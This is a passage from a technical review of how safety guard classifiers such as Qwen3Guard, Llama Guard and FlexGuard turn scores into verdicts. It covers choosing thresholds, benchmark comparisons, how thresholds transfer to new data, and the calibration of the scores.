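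Wang and Li also claim that Qwen3Guard can't have a threshold at all, because it writes structured text such as "Safety: Safe". They put this mathematically: the derivative of the decision with respect to a logit is undefined for Qwen3Guard and nonzero for their own model. This confuses the decision with the score. The score $p$ changes smoothly with the logit of the "unsafe" token,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_{\text{unsafe}}} = p\,(1-p)$$

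which is 0.24 for the car-door question. The decision is a step. Its derivative is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself, and this is true of both models. In any case, choosing a threshold doesn't require a derivative, only scores to compare it with.

The paper's results don't test the threshold either, because they give only one F1 score per benchmark for the OpenGuardrails model. On six sets of English prompts, the model averages 87.1, against 83.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode and 84.3 in loose mode. Choosing Qwen3Guard's better mode for each benchmark after seeing the scores would raise its average to 88.3. Doing the same with the OpenGuardrails model's threshold would have shown how much a continuous setting adds.

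Some of the comparison figures are also doubtful. Wang and Li list an F1 of 91.6 for the 8B Qwen3Guard in loose mode on RTP-LX's English prompts, but Qwen's developers reported 74.8.

### Reading a score from Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard gives its verdict a few tokens after its fixed opening tag, and software can read the probabilities at that position. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) computed a score from them by adding the probability of "unsafe" to half the probability of "controversial" and dividing by the total for all three labels. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, also computed scores for the 8B model, using the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens.

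Those scores ranked prompts well. Tasawong and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds. Qwen3Guard reached 94.1 out of 100 on English prompts about general safety topics, the highest of the 11 fine-tuned guard models they tested. So the limit Wang and Li describe comes from the software that reads the label rather than from the model. Chu and colleagues likewise calculated a score for Llama Guard from the probability of its first token.

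With a third label, the developer has to decide how much "controversial" should count. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 45%, "controversial" 40% and "unsafe" 15%. It outputs "safe", so the text passes in both modes. Counting "controversial" at half weight gives a score of 0.35, and counting it in full gives 0.55. The sample code in *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4*, a model card for a compressed copy of the streaming version, counts it in full, adding the "controversial" and "unsafe" probabilities and comparing the sum with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this code would block the text, even though strict mode allows it.

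### F1 peaks near a threshold of 0.1

Tasawong and colleagues ran the kind of test that *OpenGuardrails* lacks. Their benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Some items are translations of existing English safety tests, corrected by fluent speakers. Annotators wrote others about local topics such as customs and taboos. A third group consists of requests for a chatbot to write content encouraging people to do things that are unacceptable in a particular country.

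The researchers varied the threshold for three models on two tasks, classifying prompts and classifying responses. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, because the gain in precision didn't make up for the loss in recall.

LlamaGuard-3 8B's recall had a lot of room to improve. In the researchers' error analysis, when a harmful prompt came with a harmful response, the model labelled 29% of the prompts and 41% of the responses harmless. When both were harmless, it labelled both correctly 87% of the time.

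A peak at 0.1 is lower than calibrated scores would produce. F1 can be written as twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items. Flagging one more item that has a probability $p$ of being unsafe adds $2p$ to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if

$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

With calibrated scores, the best threshold for F1 is therefore half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If that maximum were 0.8, the best threshold would be 0.4. A peak at a threshold of 0.1 would imply a maximum F1 of only 0.2, and neither guard model ranks items that badly. Their AUPRC was 86.0 and 93.9 on the general English prompts. More likely, their scores are too low for this material. If the best F1 were 0.8, about 40% of the items scoring close to 0.1 would actually be harmful.

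The same formula is a reason not to adopt 0.1 everywhere. When the maximum F1 is 0.8, choosing the threshold that maximises F1 means treating a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a company may want a very different ratio. The base rate matters too. Much of this benchmark has roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful items, but in traffic where harm is rare, a threshold of 0.1 would produce far more false alarms for each harmful item caught.

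Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model with no safety fine-tuning. It favoured recall over precision throughout and often flagged harmless items. A flat curve means few items score between the thresholds tested, so moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, changes few verdicts. The model still ranked prompts fairly well, with an average AUPRC of 83.8, compared with 78.3 for ShieldGemma 9B and 80.2 for LlamaGuard-3 8B. If many harmless items score above 0.9, the useful thresholds may be 0.99 or 0.999, which a sweep in equal steps between 0 and 1 would miss. Testing thresholds at equal steps in log-odds would show whether the model can be tuned.

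Scores at the extremes also make it hard to single out disputed content. The benchmark labels an item "sensitive" when annotators had no clear majority. All three models often gave these items scores close to 0 or 1, so no middle band of scores identifies them. For the binary tests, the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. The reverse choice would probably have moved the peaks.

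### What benchmarks at default settings measure

If 0.5 is the wrong threshold for some models, benchmarks that use only printed labels will underrate them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including finance, law and social media. It took its rules from over 150 real policies and paired unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topic. On social media, precision averaged 70.1% and recall 47.9%.

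Kang and colleagues call this a conservative bias, meaning that the models produce fewer false alarms at the expense of more misses. On a balanced test set, precision is higher than recall exactly when a classifier flags fewer items than are unsafe. The result therefore fits the peaks at 0.1, and lower thresholds should raise recall.

Lowering the thresholds might raise recall only by adding many false positives, though. Treating the two averages as the results of a single classifier gives a false positive rate of about 20%, even though the models missed half of the harmful content. Many of them therefore probably ranked the items poorly. Part of the problem seems to be unfamiliar rules, since average F1 on content from Instagram was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The bias toward missing harmful content isn't universal either. On messaging content, WildGuard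 had a recall of 85.1% and an F1 of 76.0%, so its precision was lower than its recall.

Some of the general-purpose models that Hu (2026) tested in *Safety-Flag* tend to flag harmless items, while others tend to miss harmful ones. On a balanced mix of seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Comparing the models' default verdicts mostly shows where each one's built-in cut-off lies.

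Researchers can compare how well two models rank content by setting each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate. *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's report on its own guard model, includes such results for older competitors. The table gives their recall.

| Setting | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Default verdicts | 60.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% false positive rate | 64.8% | 40.3% |
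| 1% false positive rate | 32.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.1% false positive rate | 3.3% | 5.2% |

At the default thresholds, Llama Guard leads ShieldGemma by 34.5 percentage points. The lead shrinks to 24.5 points when both models are set to a 10% false positive rate, and to 12.7 points at 1%. At 0.1%, ShieldGemma is slightly ahead, though both models miss nearly all harmful content. Llama Guard is better at most useful settings, but the default comparison exaggerates its lead because ShieldGemma's default threshold makes it flag less.

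Kang and colleagues give two reasons for not using AUPRC. The first is that some hosted services return no score, which is a real obstacle. The second is a lack of evidence that token probabilities are calibrated. Calibration matters for interpreting a score as a probability of harm, but AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so a poorly calibrated model can still have a high AUPRC.

Testing at default settings remains common. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis made with NVIDIA, ran each model in its native format on 7,232 prompts, converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", and ranked the models by average F1. It also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed, and advises buyers to pick a model that errs in the direction they can better tolerate. That advice is sensible for services that return only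 labels. When scores are accessible, buyers could instead choose the model that ranks content best and then set a threshold to get the balance of errors they want.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) has a reasonable defence for using 0.5 as a common standard, which is that developers often don't know the ratio of safe to unsafe items that they would need to tune the threshold. It therefore reports AUPRC for ranking and F1 at 0.5 for a fixed decision. But how well 0.5 works also depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is. Reporting both measures at least separates a model's ranking from its default strictness.

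### Thresholds that fail on new data

A threshold tuned on one benchmark helps a company only if it also works on the company's own traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* tests this kind of transfer directly with seven general-purpose models that judge images. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on the training part of UnsafeBench, an image-safety benchmark. On UnsafeBench's test images, the average false positive rate was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on how they computed the score. On HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with text, the same thresholds gave rates of 16.2% to 17.4%.

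Calibrating the scores on UnsafeBench didn't help. With the two methods tested, the average false positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench were 17.4% and 19.5%. This is expected because a calibration formula that keeps the scores in order moves the threshold along with them. If a score of 0.7 becomes 0.4, a threshold of 0.7 also becomes 0.4, and the software flags the same items as before.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures with jailbreak detectors. These detectors read a language model's internal activity instead of a printed label, but they too need a threshold. The researchers set it for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language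 model it was reading.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought false positives back down to an acceptable level but greatly reduced recall. The table gives MTK's results for two of the language models, with recall averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

| Language model | Data used to set the threshold | False positive rate on ToxicChat | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% |
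| Llama-2 | ToxicChat | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | Dolly | 11.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3 | ToxicChat | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The detector reached high recall in the Dolly rows only because it raised far more false alarms than its target allowed. The small Dolly sample doesn't explain the extra false alarms, since equally small samples from ToxicChat gave lower false positive rates. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another set of real users' prompts, than from Dolly to either. Real prompts from a different product may therefore be a better basis for a threshold than examples written for a dataset.

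A small error in a threshold can greatly change recall. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, MTK's recall was 11.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because nearly all of these attacks scored just below the first threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's benchmark, proposes measuring how well a threshold transfers by finding the best threshold for each dataset and taking the standard deviation of their distances from the shared one. This is a useful warning sign, but a spread of 0.02 could be harmless on one dataset and let through a whole class of attacks on another. Reporting recall and false positives for each dataset at the shared threshold would be more informative.

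In these cases, a new threshold can at least restore the intended false positive rate. Sometimes the ranking fails too. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls the first problem "threshold shift" and the second "ranking collapse". The researchers moved detectors trained on one image-safety benchmark to another and used harmless examples from the new benchmark to reset the threshold for 5% false positives. Average recall was only 6.4% to 14.4%. Choosing the threshold with the new test labels raised it only slightly, to 6.9% to 14.8%, while detectors trained on the new benchmark reached 34.4% to 88.9%. The old detectors had learned features that didn't mark harm in the new images, so only retraining could fix them.

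Language can affect both the threshold a classifier needs and how well it ranks prompts. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tests a similar design outside safety, in which software accepts a model's answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise defers. The threshold that kept errors among accepted answers within 5% was 0.52 for English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. A company using one threshold for every language would therefore get different error rates in each. Guard models also ranked prompts less accurately in Tasawong and colleagues' tests on general safety topics, where average AUPRC for prompts was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Changing the threshold can't recover that loss.

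Choosing a threshold on the test data hides all of these problems. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured the effect of a similar use of test data in systems that send each request to one of several language models. Researchers often compare such a system with the best single model, and sometimes use the test results to pick that model. When Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests at random into training and test sets, the model picked on the training set produced harmful output 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often than the model picked on the test set. The difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test requests came from categories of harm absent from the training data.

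A threshold is a single number, so choosing one leaves less room to overfit a sample than choosing among as many as 44 models. The part of the drop in performance that comes from unfamiliar categories probably still applies to thresholds. The corresponding experiment for guard models would set the threshold on some kinds of harm and measure recall on the others. A random split, which puts every kind of harm on both sides, would make the threshold look more reliable than it is.

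Setting a separate threshold for each category takes more labelled data than setting one threshold for all of them. *PGuard* (2026) lists 58 thresholds for one version of its text guard, covering 29 categories in prompts and the same 29 in responses. They range from 10% to 87%. Several thresholds across the guard's versions are exactly 10%, which suggests that the search for thresholds went no lower and that the best values may be below 10%.

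Updating the model can also make a threshold obsolete. Fiddler AI, which sells a safety classifier, recommended a threshold of 0.1 for its older, uncalibrated model and 0.5 after recalibrating it in release 26.13. It warns that customers who keep 0.1 will block too much harmless content.

The most direct remedy is to collect examples from the traffic the classifier will see. According to Wang, chief executive of *OpenGuardrails*, new customers start with a week at the default sensitivity, checking only for high-risk categories such as self-harm or violence, while the system collects data for tuning. A week can supply plenty of prompts, but someone still has to label them. Under the rule from Tong and colleagues, a company that wants 95% confidence in a false positive rate of 1% needs at least 299 prompts known to be safe, and it would need a new set whenever the model or the traffic changed.

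## A direct comparison of the approaches on one benchmark

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested instructions, printed labels and adjusted thresholds on the same items. The paper introduces FlexBench, a benchmark whose correct answers depend on how strict the rules are, and FlexGuard, a guard model that rates how harmful a text is from 0 to 100. FlexGuard with tuned thresholds had the highest average F1, but tuning did little for most of the other models and made some worse.

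### One set of items, three sets of rules

Platforms differ in how strict they are. X allows consensually produced adult sexual content if users label it, while some Reddit communities require posts to be suitable for a general audience. Most benchmarks have one correct label per item, so they can't be used to test whether a classifier could apply both policies.

FlexBench has 4,000 test items, half of them prompts and half prompts with responses, sampled from public benchmarks such as ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Each item has one of five severity tiers. For example, a prompt that expresses a wish to hurt someone but mentions no method is "moderate", one that asks for specific tools is "high", and one that asks for a complete plan is "extreme". The three sets of rules divide the tiers at different points.

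| Tier | Items per task | Strict rules | Moderate rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,000 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Low | 250 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Moderate | 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| High | 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Extreme | 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Share unsafe | | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |

A language model drafted the labels. Five annotators checked and corrected the drafts in two rounds, so two people saw each item, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. With drafts to start from, each annotator got through 90 items an hour instead of about 25. The researchers set aside another 400 items for choosing thresholds.

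### The three approaches on prompts

GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, received written instructions for each set of rules and answered "allow" or "refuse". For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, Ding and colleagues computed an unsafe score from the label logits and used the validation items to choose a threshold for each set of rules. They chose thresholds for FlexGuard's severity score the same way, and also tried fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, which follow from the tier definitions. The table gives F1 in percent, and its last row is calculated for a classifier that flags every prompt.

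| Method | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, written instructions | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 | 73.26 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned thresholds | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 | 75.10 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 | 80.29 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 | 81.78 |
| Flagging everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 | 53.74 |

With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by only 1 point under strict rules, but by 8 under moderate rules and 11 under loose ones. Applying strict rules means judging whether a prompt is harmful at all, which is close to what Qwen3Guard was trained to do, while applying loose rules means judging how harmful it is. Training on labels does little to make a model score an extreme prompt above a moderate one if both are clearly unsafe, and adjusting the threshold can't correct how the model ranks them.

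Qwen3Guard's fall from 83.01 to 67.06, which Ding and colleagues describe as a sign of brittleness, is partly due to fewer items counting as unsafe under looser rules. A classifier with 85% recall and a 15% false positive rate under all three sets of rules would have an F1 of 85 under strict rules, 81 under moderate ones and 74 under loose ones. Qwen3Guard's lead over a classifier that flags everything grows from 16 points to 27 as the rules loosen. Comparing models under the same rules is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores under different rules.

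GPT-5's results are a weak test of written instructions. In the paper's appendix, its decision standard for prompts is identical under the strict and moderate rules. Both versions allow high-level content that nobody could act on, although mild content of this kind is unsafe under the strict rules. Both also include a check for whether "the response" is a refusal, even though GPT-5 has only a user's prompt to judge. For responses, the moderate and loose standards are identical. Unless the appendix contains a copying error, GPT-5's instructions omitted some of the differences it was supposed to apply. GPT-5 also received only a short standard, while the annotators had a detailed rubric for each category.

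Given the same kind of instructions, Doubao-1.8, a general-purpose model from ByteDance, averaged 77.26 on prompts, higher than any tuned guard model except FlexGuard. So even flawed instructions can work about as well as thresholds applied to a score that wasn't trained to measure severity.

The gaps are smaller on responses, where FlexGuard with tuned thresholds averaged 80.29, GPT-5 77.43 and Qwen3Guard 76.61. The paper's text gives FlexGuard's lead over GPT-5 as 9.64%, but the averages in its table differ by 2.86 points, or 3.7%.

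### What tuning added to the printed labels

The appendix also gives results for the models' default verdicts, which show how much the thresholds contributed. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) designed BingoGuard, one of the other models, to predict a level of harm as well as a safe or unsafe label. Ding and colleagues tuned the harm level at which it flags. The table gives F1 on prompts.

| Model | Verdict | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
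|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Strict mode | 82.55 | 71.36 | 54.75 |
| Qwen3Guard | Loose mode | 58.02 | 64.65 | 66.74 |
| Qwen3Guard | Tuned threshold | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |
| BingoGuard | Default label | 80.98 | 79.07 | 67.13 |
| BingoGuard | Tuned level | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 |
| WildGuard | Default label | 79.02 | 74.80 | 59.97 |
| WildGuard | Tuned threshold | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 |
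| Llama Guard 3 | Default label | 48.28 | 54.00 | 56.63 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Tuned threshold | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 |

For Qwen3Guard, the tuned threshold beat the better of the two modes by less than half a point under strict and loose rules, and by 3.9 points under moderate ones. This would be expected if the modes suit strict and loose rules, and a threshold can also be set for moderate ones. A company whose policy matches one of the modes would gain almost nothing from tuning.

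Tuning did worse on responses than leaving Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Loose mode had an F1 of 70.59 under strict rules, 82.20 under moderate ones and 80.69 under loose ones, and the tuned thresholds were 1.0 to 1.4 points lower in each case. One possible reason is that the paper's formula for the score uses only the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens and drops the probability of "controversial". Another is that the validation set had only 400 items. If these were split between tasks and tiers in the same proportions as the test set, only 50 responses were unsafe under loose rules, so missing one lowered recall by two points.

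BingoGuard lost 6.5 points on prompts under moderate rules after tuning. It has only a few levels to choose from, so picking the wrong one on the validation set can lower its score substantially. But PKU-SafeRLHF, another model that predicts levels, gained between 5 and 14 points on responses. Its default labels had been the weakest or second weakest under every set of rules, so it had more room to improve.

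The labels explain some of the low scores on responses, because the strict rules in the annotation rubric include an unusual clause. If the user's request is dangerous, an answer counts as benign only if it refuses or gives relevant legal or safety information. A nonsensical answer to a question about bombs is therefore unsafe under the strict rules, even if it contains nothing harmful. Guard models that look for harmful content would pass it, and lowering their thresholds would probably flag many other harmless answers before this one.

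### When the best F1 comes from flagging everything

Llama Guard 3's tuned F1 under strict rules is 66.67 on prompts and 66.67 on responses. That is also the F1 of a classifier that flags everything. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the base rate $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 54.55 when 37.5% of items are unsafe and 66.67 when half are. WildGuard's tuned F1 scores on responses are the same, 54.55 under moderate rules and 66.67 under strict rules. This match implies that WildGuard may have flagged every response, though Ding and colleagues don't report that any classifier did.

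Maximising F1 can lead to this outcome. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a classifier's scores carry no information, the highest expected F1 comes from flagging every item, whatever the base rate. Suppose a test set has $a$ unsafe items and the classifier flags $c$ items at random. On average, $c\pi$ of those flags are correct, so the expected F1 is

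$$\frac{2c\pi}{a+c}$$

This always rises with $c$, because each extra flag increases the numerator by a larger proportion than the denominator. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect in software that tags medical articles from a list of 26,853 subject terms. Where the software had lost the features needed to recognise a rare term, maximising F1 separately for each term made it apply that term very often.

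Llama Guard's scores carry some information, but under strict rules it misses so many unsafe prompts that flagging everything gives a higher F1 than its default labels. Its default F1 of 48.28 implies that at least 40% of the prompts it passed were unsafe under those rules. That share is more than half the F1, or about 24%, which is the level above which flagging those prompts as well raises F1. A search limited to these two options would flag everything, though no company could use a filter that blocks every prompt. A limit on the false positive rate would have ruled out that threshold.

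A good threshold search should have found something better than either option. In IBM's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 64.8% of unsafe items at a 10% false positive rate, which would give an F1 of 74 on a set that is half unsafe. FlexBench's mildest unsafe items may be harder to detect, but Llama Guard's tuned results under moderate and loose rules are also suspicious, because they equal its default results to two decimal places on both tasks. The search may have tried too few thresholds in the range where most of the model's scores lie. Tasawong and colleagues had found the best F1 for this model near a threshold of 0.1.

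The WildGuard figures need another explanation. Its default labels have an F1 of 77.54 on responses under moderate rules, so a search for the highest F1 should not have produced a tuned result of 54.55 unless the validation items were very different from the test items. A mistake in computing the scores or applying the threshold seems more likely. WildGuard's tuned F1 of 66.67 under strict rules is ambiguous, because its default labels have exactly the same F1 and clearly don't flag everything. We can therefore be reasonably sure that maximising F1 led to flagging everything only for Llama Guard's two results under strict rules. Because both models' tuned results are in doubt, Qwen3Guard is the paper's only fair test of a threshold on an ordinary guard model.

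### How FlexGuard learns its score

FlexGuard starts from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and learns from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public datasets with binary labels. Ding and colleagues turned those labels into severity scores and trained the model in four steps:

1. A stronger model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, acted as a judge. It followed the rubric to give each text a harm category, a score from 0 to 100 and a written explanation.
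2. The researchers adjusted the score to agree with the dataset's label. They squeezed scores for texts labelled "safe" into the range from 0 to 40, and scores for texts labelled "unsafe" into the range from 40 to 100.
3. The model learned to imitate the judge's explanations, categories and adjusted scores.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right category and for giving a score close to the adjusted one. The model wrote eight answers to each text, and training made the better ones more likely.

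The adjustment in the second step has a large effect on the middle of the scale.

| Judge's score | Adjusted score if labelled "safe" | Adjusted score if labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 46 |
| 30 | 12 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 70 | 28 | 82 |
| 90 | 36 | 94 |

The rubric's band for low severity runs from about 20 to 40. After the adjustment, a text can fall strictly inside that band only if the judge scored it above 50 and its dataset label was safe. So FlexGuard's examples of mild harm are mostly texts where the judge's score conflicted with the original annotators' label. The adjustment raised the judge's agreement with human annotators by about two points on each task, a modest improvement for such a large change to the scores.

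The reward for the score in the fourth step is

$$2 - \frac{4\,|\hat r - r|}{\max(r,\,100-r)}$$

where $r$ is the adjusted score and $\hat r$ is the one FlexGuard wrote. The denominator is the largest error possible for that text, so the reward runs from −2 to 2. An error of 10 points costs 0.80 when the right score is 50, but only 0.44 when it is 90. That puts more pressure on the model to be accurate in the middle of the range, where the thresholds are.

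To find out which parts of the training mattered, the researchers trained several variants and tuned thresholds for them. The table gives average F1 over the three sets of rules.

| Training | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels only | 64.31 | 64.60 |
| Random scores, low for "safe" and high for "unsafe" | 64.55 | 58.52 |
| Judge's scores, adjusted to the labels | 77.85 | 77.67 |
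| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the category | 69.69 | 65.75 |
| Full method | 81.78 | 80.29 |

The variant in the second row is the most useful control. It produced a number from 0 to 100, but its training scores contained no information about severity beyond the binary label. On prompts it did no better than label training, and on responses it did 6 points worse. A wider range of numbers doesn't help by itself, so the gain came from training the model on scores that rank harmful texts by severity, which lets a threshold separate more severe texts from less severe ones.

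Switching from labels to the judge's adjusted scores added 13.5 points on prompts, and the full method added only another 3.9, although Ding and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the largest additional gain. Rewarding the category without the score lost much of the earlier gain.

The measured gain over label training is probably too large. WildGuard, which was also trained on WildGuardMix, averaged 71.26 on the same prompts with its default labels, 7 points more than the variant trained on labels alone. FlexGuard was also trained to write out the judge's reasoning before its score, so the first and last rows differ in more than the kind of training target.

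### How harmful, as opposed to how likely

FlexGuard's number is a severity score, not a probability. A probability of 0.95 for violence would mean that the text is very probably violent, but the violence could be mild. Ding and colleagues call the score "calibrated", meaning that they adjusted it to the binary labels. They didn't test whether 80% of texts scored 80 are unsafe, and the score isn't designed to have that property.

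The difference between the approaches matters most under loose rules. Suppose a guard model gives a crude insult an unsafe score of 0.95 and a veiled request for a poison recipe 0.40. No threshold on those scores works for a company that tolerates insults but not poison recipes, because any threshold that passes the insult also passes the poison request. If a severity model gives the insult 45 and the poison request 90, a threshold of 60 passes the insult and blocks the request.

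A severity score can hide uncertainty. Suppose that for a certain kind of ambiguous question, the adjusted score in the training data is 95 in 30% of cases and 5 in the other 70%. FlexGuard's reward falls in proportion to the size of the error, so the best score is the median, 5, rather than the mean, 32. After ideal training, FlexGuard would always give such questions a 5, and no sensible threshold would catch them. The cost rule would flag them if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, because the 30% chance of serious harm exceeds the resulting threshold of 25%.

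A classifier can report both probability and severity. AssemblyAI's moderation service for transcripts returns three probabilities for each kind of sensitive content it detects, one for each level of severity, which add up to 1. A developer could estimate how harmful each level is, then use the probabilities to compare the expected harm with the harm of a false alarm. The comparison would still depend on whether the probabilities were accurate.

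FlexGuard's score also varies from run to run. The researchers used a temperature of 1, so the model sampled its output at random, including the digits of the score. A text might get 38 in one run and 44 in the next, and a threshold of 40 would pass it the first time and block it the second. The researchers averaged F1 over three runs but didn't report how often verdicts changed. The sample code on the model card, Hugging Face's *FlexGuard-LLaMA3.1-Instruct-8B*, sets the temperature to 0. Thresholds tuned on sampled scores may not suit scores produced at that setting, so a company that uses it should tune its thresholds with it too. The card also describes a version built on Llama 3.1, while the main results come from the version built on Qwen3, which is another reason to tune again.

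### FlexGuard's advantages in the test

Ding and colleagues designed both FlexBench and FlexGuard, the model that won on it. That is common, but here the model that drafted the benchmark's labels and the judge that produced FlexGuard's training scores also followed the same rubric. The draft labels agreed with the human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. The paper reports the same figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro in a separate check on 1,000 training texts, so one model may have done both the drafting and the judging. If annotators spending 40 seconds on an item left some of that model's mistakes uncorrected, FlexGuard gets credit for having learned them.

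Agreement of 63% to 70% is only moderate for a teacher, though the judge ordered texts much better than it placed them in tiers. The rank correlation between its scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. When GPT-5 was the judge in the same check, it agreed with the annotators on only about half of the texts, so some of its low F1 on FlexBench may come from rating severity differently. The paper doesn't report how often the human annotators agreed with each other, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement any classifier could avoid.

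FlexGuard was also trained on texts similar to those in FlexBench. About a third of FlexBench's prompts and a fifth of its responses come from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest, whose training portions were used to train FlexGuard. The researchers removed exact duplicates but not close paraphrases. Several of the other guard models were also trained on similar texts, so this is a smaller concern than the shared rubric.

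Most of FlexGuard's lead disappears on public benchmarks with one fixed set of labels. Its individual F1 scores average 84.2 on five sets of prompts and 87.6 on six sets of responses, compared with 84.0 and 87.6 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. (The FlexGuard paper lists its average on responses as 88.32, but the six scores in the table don't average to that.) On this evidence, a company with one stable policy has little reason to prefer FlexGuard, especially since FlexGuard has to write eight steps of reasoning before it gives a score.

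All the texts are in English, and according to the Hugging Face card, scores may shift with language, subject and slang. The paper also reports only F1, not FlexGuard's recall with false positives held to 1%. That recall is worth measuring because FlexGuard reasons before it scores, and reasoning first greatly reduced recall at that limit in Chegini and colleagues' tests. FlexGuard's training on intermediate scores might prevent this.

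The comparison also omits the most direct alternative to an adjustable threshold, a separate classifier trained for each set of rules. The variant trained on binary labels used only the datasets' original labels, not labels for the strict or loose policy. Ding and colleagues could have used the judge's scores to label the same training texts under each of the three sets of rules, then trained a classifier on each set of labels. If those classifiers matched FlexGuard's F1, the gain would come from the severity information in the judge's scores, and the main benefit of the continuous score would be avoiding the need to train and run three models.

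## Measurements of whether the reported scores can be trusted

Tuning a threshold on labelled examples only requires scores that rank items correctly. Calibration matters when a developer wants to apply the cost rule, tell a reviewer how likely a flagged prompt is to be harmful, or choose a threshold before labelling any traffic. Most guard models' scores aren't calibrated well enough for these uses without correction, and the simplest corrections work well only with labelled data that resembles the traffic.

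### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on seven sets of prompts, four sets of responses and a separate set of jailbreak attempts. ECE is the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and how often they are right. The table gives the ECE of six of the models in percent. Aegis-Guard Permissive is NVIDIA's retrained version of Llama Guard. MD-Judge classifies only responses.

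| Model | Prompts, average | Prompts, lowest and highest | Responses, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0–68.1 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2–34.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6–33.4 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 8.2–59.4 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4–33.8 | 18.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |

Liu and colleagues regard an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as poor, and all nine models exceed that on average. The three Llama Guards, WildGuard and two classifiers from the HarmBench project tend to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts. The two Aegis-Guard models and MD-Judge didn't tend to be overconfident, but their scores were also inaccurate.

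The Llama Guards' confident mistakes are mostly "safe" verdicts. On WildGuardTest prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones. This is consistent with Tasawong and colleagues' finding that the model's best F1 came at a threshold near 0.1. The pattern reversed on HarmBench responses, where the same model missed 3.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones.

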